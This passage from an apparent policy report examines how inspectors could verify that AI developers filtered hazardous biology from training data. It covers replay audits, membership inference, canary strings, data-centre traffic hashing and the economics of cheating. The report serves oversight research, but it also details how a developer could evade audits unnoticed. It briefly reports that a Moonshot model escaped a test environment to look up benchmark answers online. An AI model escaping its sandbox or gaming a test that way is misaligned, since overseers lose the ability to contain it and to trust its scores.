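Sampling is the other difficulty. Each step in the main phase of the OPEN-1B run processed about 4.7 million tokens, or some 3,500 documents of average length. Nearly all of the 4,000 papers would fit into a single step, and an inspector who replayed 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of replaying that one. If the developer placed one paper in each of 4,000 steps, replaying 60 random steps would give a 95% chance of finding at least one paper. A developer worried about inspection would therefore concentrate the papers, although the model would probably learn less from them in one step than spread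 over thousands.

Checking every training step would require about as much computing as the original run. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. They can do this because all of Gensyn's data is public, unlike a frontier developer's.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a more targeted way to choose which training steps to check. It is designed for fine-tuning, where a customer pays an outside company to adapt a model. The company seals a record of each step, including the loss and the size of the update, before the auditor draws a random sample. With 200 steps and 10 checks, simple random sampling finds a single bad step 5% of the time and at least one of five bad steps 23% of the time, so *ReplayAudit* samples steps with unusual records at a higher rate. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the unusual group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered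 learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. The method cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, but increased it by 38% when skipped updates stayed outside the unusual group.

A few virology papers in a batch of thousands of documents might not look unusual. A dishonest developer could also report false values for some training steps, which the auditor would discover only by replaying those steps. Replaying later steps would not reveal the added papers, because each later step can be a correct calculation from weights that the papers had already changed.

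Xia and colleagues showed that exact replay does not always need Gensyn's specialised software. Using deterministic settings, they reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Pretraining on thousands of chips is harder to reproduce, and an inspector may not own the same hardware. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hardware problem by reproducing the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips exactly on an ordinary processor, so that a correct calculation no longer looks wrong because the inspector's machine rounds differently.

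All these replays require someone to access the documents and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest a disconnected computing cluster that both sides trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes replaying blocks of training inside secure enclaves and checking many blocks in parallel. However, this method accepts small numerical differences between the original and the replay, so small additions might still go unnoticed.

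Cryptographic proofs could hide the data, but they differ in what they prove. *zkLLMPoT* proves only a property of the finished model, calculated in a single pass. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of training steps, so the method can certify fairly large models, but the certificate doesn't show which documents the model learned from.

### Guessing from the finished model

If the developer's records are missing or suspect, an inspector might try to infer from the model alone whether it trained on a document the filter discarded. Researchers call this membership inference. They usually measure how well the model predicts the document, since models tend to predict text from their training data better than new text.

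Tests of whether a document was in a model's training data give only a weak signal. Researchers measure these tests by AUC, the probability that a test scores a random training document higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 such tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, after matching the seen and unseen documents for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best two tests averaged 0.68, but one of them reached only 0.59 on pretraining data. Results were better for the later training stages, mainly because collections of mathematics problems are easy to detect.

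Using much more computing power doesn't solve the problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models to see how a model behaves with and without a given document. With 128 comparison models for each target, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, and it was 0.553 for their largest target, which had about 1 billion parameters. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. A developer that repeated a hazardous collection several times might therefore be easier to catch, but no inspector could train 128 comparison models the size of a frontier model.

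Even a far better test would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a developer put back 4,000 of the 34.5 million documents that the strong filter removed, and a test caught all 4,000 while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. The test would wrongly flag about 345,000 documents, so only about one in 90 flagged documents would be one the developer had put back.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes the more basic objection that nobody can measure the false-positive rate on a real commercial model. Measuring it would require knowing how the same model would have behaved without the document, which would mean retraining it many times. Researchers often estimate the rate from documents the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles cover different events in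 a different style, so the model may predict them less accurately for reasons other than their absence from the training data.

Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts of it doesn't work either. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model whose developer removed the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still predict the real text better than a version in which the hero has a different name, because it would have learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages. Similarly, a filter for hazardous biology may remove a well-known paper on virus transmission but correctly keep news reports and policy articles that discuss it. The model could then predict parts of the paper suspiciously well, even though the developer had applied the filter as agreed.

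### Random markers that the model should never have learned

Zhang and colleagues recommend a sounder test that uses random strings, often called canaries. An inspector could add them to the planted test documents described earlier, which the filter should remove. For each document, the test works as follows:

1. The inspector generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, such as nine-digit reference numbers.
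2. A random draw selects one of them, and the inspector puts it in the document and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. After training, the inspector measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 strings and ranks them.

If the model never trained on the marker, nothing distinguishes the marker from the 999 unused strings, and every rank is equally likely. The probability that it lands among the best *k* of *N* strings by luck is therefore at most

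k / N

A place in the top ten of 1,000 has at most a 1% chance of being a false alarm. The inspector doesn't have to retrain the model or know anything else about its data. But the calculation requires that the draw was random and that the marker influenced no other document. A meaningless number that no reader would quote should meet the second condition.

A single marker may leave too faint a trace to detect, especially if it appeared only once in the training data, but an inspector can combine many. If the model was trained on none of 1,000 markers, their average position in the ranking would be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. An average of 47% or lower would then have a probability of about 1 in 2,000. The inspector could therefore detect even a slight effect from each marker, as long as the developer had put back a large share of the marked documents.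 If the developer had restored only one journal collection, the inspector would need many markers in that collection.

The developer must not be able to recognise and delete the marker strings. Zhang and colleagues show one hidden in a web page's code, but the program that extracts text for a training corpus might drop it, so an inspector should put the strings in the visible text. The inspector also needs the probabilities the model assigns to each string, because ordinary chatbot answers are not enough.

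A positive result would be strong evidence that the model trained on a document the filter should have removed. It would not show whether someone deliberately put the document back or the filter crashed. A negative result is much less informative, since the model may have trained on the markers without retaining them, or the developer may have added hazardous documents that had no markers.

Zhang and colleagues also accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of long passages as evidence that it was trained on them. This is less certain for ordinary text, because a model might stitch a passage together from fragments in other sources, as in the experiments that Shen and colleagues cite. A long random string would avoid the problem, since a model could hardly assemble one that way.

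### Recording what enters the cluster

Undeclared documents have to reach the training computers before a model can train on them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes recording all data entering or leaving a data centre. Devices on every cable would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer stored the original data. The inspector could later pick any hash and require the developer to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

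Neither side would have to trust the other's equipment. Passive splitters in the optical fibres would give each side a copy of the signals, so the developer could confirm that only hashes left the building and the inspector could confirm that the hashes were genuine. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of traffic for a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million at most, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They have published a design but have not yet built the device.

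The record would help verify a hazard filter because it could reveal data that the developer never lists, which Merkle trees and reruns don't address. If a collection of journal articles entered the cluster over the network, the inspector would have its hashes, and the developer would have to explain them. This works best if the developer screens its data elsewhere and sends only the retained set to the training cluster. If the filter runs inside the cluster, hazardous documents enter legitimately along with the rest, and the record can't show which of them the model trained on.

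Random checks would again miss small additions. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. If the 4,000 papers made up 0.001% of the records, the inspector would need about 300,000 checks for similar confidence. A complete comparison might be more practical, because the Deep Ignorance pretraining text is only about 2 terabytes and a cluster that served no customers would receive little besides training data and software.

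The proposal mainly serves a different purpose, stopping a developer from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It does not limit hidden messages in incoming data, so a developer could disguise journal articles as something harmless. It also depends on separate physical monitoring, since someone could carry a hard disk into the building. It would not cover data already inside when the recording began, or detect hazardous text that another model wrote within the cluster. Even so, smuggling a collection past such a record would be harder for a developer than leaving it off a list.

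### Annealing, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Later stages of training can undo the effect of the first filter, so the data for each stage needs the same screening and the same evidence linking it to the model. The weights at the start of each later stage should match the last checkpoint of the stage before, and the released weights should match the final checkpoint. Otherwise a developer could document every declared stage properly and still insert an undeclared one.

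The method of Choi and colleagues can cover several datasets in a row, with a new seed for each. But in their smallest Pythia model, the traces of recent documents became fainter near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Annealing, which uses a high share of scientific text, happens then. The traces remained clear in the 1-billion-parameter model, so this may be less of a problem for large models.

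Fine-tuning runs are often short enough for an inspector to replay in full, so the inspector doesn't have to choose which steps to check. Akgül and colleagues offer a more private option for small runs. For every step, their system proves that the documents belong to a dataset the developer committed to in advance, and that the new weights follow from the old ones. It then combines the proofs for all the steps into one short proof.

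Reinforcement learning is harder to cover. The model learns from scores on answers it produces during training, so much of the training text doesn't exist before the run starts. The developer can't hash that text in advance to fix the seed, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. An agreement could still require the developer to record the prompts, answers and any documents the model retrieves, and to run the agreed filter on them. That would catch hazardous text in the records, but the inspector would have weaker evidence that the records were complete.

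### Test scores as a warning sign

An inspector who has the developer's checkpoints could run WMDP-Bio on every one, not just on the finished model, to see roughly when the model learned about hazardous biology. If the score rose sharply within one segment of training, the inspector could replay that segment first.

On the version of the test that scores each option separately, chance typically moves a score by about 1.3 percentage points. A jump of five or six points, about half the difference that the strong filter made in Deep Ignorance, would need an explanation. The cause might be innocent, such as a switch to an annealing mixture with more permitted biology, and the declared data for that segment should show whether the developer made that switch.

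A surprisingly high final score on WMDP-Bio is likewise a reason to replay more of the run, but a low score should not exempt a developer from any of these checks, because the 4,000 papers might all describe one method that the benchmark doesn't test.

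## Why developers may weaken a filter, and what would deter them

How much checking an agreement needs depends partly on what a developer would gain by weakening the filter. Running a filter takes little computing, but it removes useful science along with the hazardous text, so a developer would gain more from keeping that science than from saving computing.

### What filtering costs the developer

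O'Brien and colleagues printed some of the annealing documents that their two-stage filter removed, including a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a summary of research on lung-transplant rejection and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. A drug company would want its model to know all of this. The blocklist alone removes even more. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, mostly general biology, in the smaller test set.

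Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests:

| Filter in pretraining, then in annealing | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist, blocklist ("strong") | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist, both stages ("weak") | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% | 57.88% |
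| Both stages, both stages | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% | 57.37% |
| Both stages, blocklist | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% | 56.22% |

Nearly all of the weak filter's gain in average score comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Removing virology papers has no obvious connection to that skill, so the averages may not show that filtering improves a model. LAMBADA scores also seem to shift easily, since they rose by 7.6 to 9.7 points when the team briefly trained two of the models on multiple-choice questions. PIQA and HellaSwag, which test common sense, also have little to do with biology.

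MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, is more relevant, and all four filters lowered scores on it, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Only four of the subjects are biological, so a small change in the overall score could hide a large loss in biology. If all subjects counted equally, a loss of 20 points in each of those four would lower the overall score by only 1.4 points.

Chen and colleagues varied the threshold of Anthropic's filter and found that aggressive settings mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology questions. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop in those subjects, or in prose, code, mathematics or MMLU as a whole.

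Neither experiment shows what a filter would cost a company that sells a frontier model to biologists. Both teams replaced the text they removed, Chen and colleagues by drawing their filtered data from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues by substituting other scientific documents for those the weak filter removed from annealing. A developer that already trains on nearly all the published virology it can get would have little left to replace what a filter removed. Both teams also tested their models with exam questions, while a paying laboratory wants help designing experiments and interpreting results.

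Deep Ignorance's separate test of harmless biology also leaves out virology and medical genetics, because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. If filtering removed a model's knowledge of ordinary virology, that test would not detect the loss, and the lower score on WMDP-Bio would look like evidence that the filter worked. In the protein models described earlier, filtering made predictions about viral mutations less accurate, and a vaccine designer might pay for those predictions. A developer could therefore reasonably fear that a filter would drive away customers even if public tests showed almost no loss of useful capability.

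### Moonshot's cuts to hacking data

One company has measured the effect of removing hazardous data from a model close to the frontier, although the hazard was hacking. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks. The cuts did not include data from K3's original pretraining.

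Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that K3 had solved 33.3% and that V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek, solved 85.7%.

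Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The cuts prevented 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the new hacking ability seems to have come with general skill at coding, so Moonshot could have removed much more of it only by damaging the coding skill its customers pay for. Facts about particular viruses are probably easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, but skill at planning laboratory work may not be.

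The cuts also moved Moonshot's model from 4.8 points ahead of DeepSeek's to 4.7 points behind. Few companies would advertise a lead in hacking, but a lead in virology could win contracts with research laboratories. Anyone can test the released weights, but only Moonshot has the version trained without the cuts, so outsiders can't confirm how much difference the cuts made.

### Violations and quiet dilution

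Skipping the filter or putting rejected papers back would plainly break the agreement, so a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect is more likely to weaken the filter through small changes, each of which it can justify on technical grounds. The people who benefit from these changes often work in a different department from those who signed the agreement.

| Change | Who gains | Record that would expose it |
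|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The team that trains the model, which keeps more biology text | The committed settings file and the stored scores |
| More exempted sources | The team that licensed a costly collection, and its publisher | A dated list of exemptions, matched to the incoming list |
| Narrower definition of hazard | Sales staff with customers in the excluded field | Old and new labelling rules, applied to the same documents |
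| Slower updates | Engineers who avoid screening the data again | A log of when someone proposed each change and when it took effect |
| Tuning to the inspector's test set | The filter team, whose work the test judges | A log of test attempts, and results on fresh hidden documents |

Some of these changes may not break the agreement. If it requires "a suitable threshold", the developer can choose one by deciding how much data it is willing to lose. O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold to remove about 5% of the annealing data. Nobody pressed them to keep more, but a commercial team could use the same method and remove only 1%.

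Narrowing the definition is probably the hardest change to challenge, because experts disagree in good faith about where hazardous biology begins. WMDP-Bio covers six topics, one of which is research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. A sample question asks which vector works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is ordinary knowledge in gene therapy. A developer with gene-therapy customers could argue credibly for dropping the topic. The filter would run exactly as agreed, with every score recorded, but the model would learn about viral vectors. An inspector would need a fixed set of documents that experts had labelled under both definitions to see what had changed.

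A definition can also loosen without anyone rewriting it. Maier reports that Moonshot does not want open models to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that it partly justifies releasing K3.1 Pro by saying the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under such a standard, the permitted level of danger rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. An agreement on biology should therefore define hazards by subject, not by what other models can already do.

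Engineers can gradually fit a filter to the test set without intending to cheat, by trying many settings and keeping the one that scores best. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues did little tuning of their classifier. A developer facing a penalty for a low score would find that restraint harder, so the inspector should add new documents to the test set after the developer has committed to its filter.

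### Reasons to filter well, and to filter too much

Some developers want a strong filter anyway. If someone used a model in an attack, its developer would want to show a court that the relevant material had been removed from the training data. A filter can also improve a company's image. Moonshot drew scrutiny in August, when its model K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Two months later, Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) highlighted the company's restraint in its headline.

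Open-weight developers have the clearest motive to filter, since users can remove most other safeguards. A closed developer might want the filter for its safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers arguing that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the dangerous ability, and filtering is one way to build such a model. Developers with these motives might welcome an inspection, because it would distinguish them from competitors that only announce a filter.

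An agreement that punishes developers only for the hazardous documents they miss can also push them to remove too much. A company whose customers mostly write software could delete every virology paper with little harm to its business. An inspector sampling the documents it kept would find almost nothing wrong, but the model would be less useful to biologists.

Removing more text also does not reliably make a model safer. In Deep Ignorance, the strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one, and the model trained on the remaining data scored 1.6 points lower on MMLU. But the two models scored almost the same on the stricter versions of WMDP-Bio. Chen and colleagues removed documents flagged by either their classifier or a list of dangerous names, and likewise found no consistent improvement in the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

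### When cheating pays

A simple model of inspection compares what a developer gains by cheating, *G*, with the penalty *F* multiplied by the probability *p* of detection. Cheating pays when

G > p × F

Suppose that a looser filter would bring in $25 million of extra sales, the penalty for cheating is $100 million, and the developer's records would reveal the change 60% of the time (these figures are invented). The expected penalty is $60 million, so the developer does better to comply. It would profit from cheating only if the chance of detection were below 25%. California's data transparency law allows a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation, so even certain detection would not deter this developer unless the state could count more than 10,000 violations.

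The calculation changes when the violation can pass for an honest classifier error. Suppose the inspector has no useful records and relies on a sample of 300,000 retained documents. The agreed filter leaves 1 hazardous document in 100,000, and the loosened one leaves 1.5. The sample will contain an average of 3 hazardous documents if the developer is honest and 4.5 if it is cheating. If the inspector acts on finding six or more, it will act against an honest developer 8.4% of the time and a cheating one 29.7% of the time.

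A developer with six hits can plausibly blame bad luck. If the inspector accepts that excuse, the expected penalty is zero. If the inspector penalises every such result, a cheating developer expects to pay $29.7 million, but an honest one also expects to pay $8.4 million. Cheating adds only $21.3 million to the bill and brings in $25 million, so it pays. With *h* as the chance of penalising an honest developer, the condition becomes

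G > (p − h) × F

Raising the penalty to $120 million would be just enough to deter this violation, but an honest developer would then expect to lose about $10 million per inspection. Gathering better evidence would be fairer. If the sample were ten times larger and the inspector penalised any developer with 38 or more hits, about 87% of cheating developers and 9% of honest ones would be penalised.

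The deterrence model covers only financial motives. Scher, writing about restrictions on AI research, notes that people and companies obey laws for many reasons besides the expected punishment. A state that wants the hazardous capability for itself might ignore any fine. Penalties also can't undo the release of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the inspector should check such a model before its release.

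### Changing the incentives

The inspection model supports penalising faulty records rather than bad intent. An inspector can rarely prove why an engineer raised a threshold, but can show that the settings file does not match its deposited hash or that a collection skipped the filter without notice. It is also much easier for an honest developer to keep its records in order than to control which documents its classifier misses. If 1% of honest developers and 60% of cheating ones had such a fault, a $43 million penalty would deter the $25 million violation and cost an honest developer about $430,000 on average.

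Under strict penalties for missing records, a developer that lost records in a server crash might be punished as harshly as one that committed fraud. The agreement could set much lower penalties for gaps that developers report before the inspection, which would also give them a reason to look for gaps. However, a developer can keep perfect records of a poor filter, so penalties for missing records can't replace a limit on how many hazardous documents the filter misses.

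If an independent body controlled the classifier, the developer could no longer set the threshold, define what counts as hazardous or choose when to update the classifier. But an outside body that would be blamed for an attack, and would lose nothing when a model knows less biology, has a strong incentive to filter too much. Developers should therefore be able to appeal against removals, with a fixed deadline for decisions and a record of each one. The developer would also still run the pipeline, so it could exempt a source from filtering.

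Limiting both the hazardous text a filter misses and the harmless text it removes would discourage developers from filtering too much as well as too little. Precision would be a poor measure for the second limit, because it depends on how rare hazardous documents are. A better measure is the share of a fixed reference collection of harmless biology that the filter removes. A suitable collection already exists for WMDP-Bio, with 66,360 papers on general biology that exclude the benchmark's hazardous topics. Perhaps no existing filter could satisfy both limits. It would be better for the parties to find that out in a trial before they sign than after a developer has trained a model. If the limits do conflict, exceeding the one on harmless text could trigger a review of the filter instead of a fine.

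Holding competitors to the same rules would reduce the fear of falling behind, which may be the main pressure on developers that would prefer to comply. DeepSeek's higher score on Moonshot's hacking test shows how one company's restraint can leave a competitor ahead. Common rules could also make cheating more profitable, because a company that secretly kept virology data would be the only one selling a model trained on it. Competitors would then have a strong motive to test that model and report suspicious results, though test scores would only be grounds for an investigation. Developers outside the agreement are harder to deal with. A government could apply the rule to every model sold in its market, but it could not stop people from downloading foreign weights.

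Separate access for vetted users would reduce the gain from cheating, since the developer could sell the removed knowledge legally. The developer could train a second model on unfiltered data, but that would require another training run. The masking method of Shilov and colleagues, which has worked only in small models, might produce both versions from a single run, because the developer could keep a copy of the model before deleting the part that holds the hazardous knowledge. In their Wikipedia experiment, retraining the stripped model to its former level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, as much as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed to reach that level.

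Either way, a model with the full knowledge would exist, and someone could steal it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models instead give everyone the filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use research. The developer could log each search and withdraw access, and a thief who took the weights would not get the database. Their filtered models answered questions well when given the relevant abstract, but answering such questions is much easier than doing research. Specialists might still prefer a model that had learned the field.

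Protected whistleblowers would make detection more likely where inspection is weakest. Random checks could easily miss a single restored journal collection, but a tip that named it would lead an inspector to it. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, an engineer could receive $10 million to $30 million from the $100 million penalty above.

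Large rewards for informants might attract false accusations, or tempt an employee to stay silent while a violation and its penalty grow. Good records would let the inspector dismiss a false tip quickly, and the agreement could reduce the reward for anyone who knowingly delayed. Only a few people may know that a filter's threshold was changed, and in a state project they may fear prison more than they want money. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and requiring signed statements of compliance from at least five employees in different divisions. For a filter, the signers could include the engineers who load the data and the staff who license it. A developer hiding an exemption would then have to persuade several people to lie or keep them from finding out.
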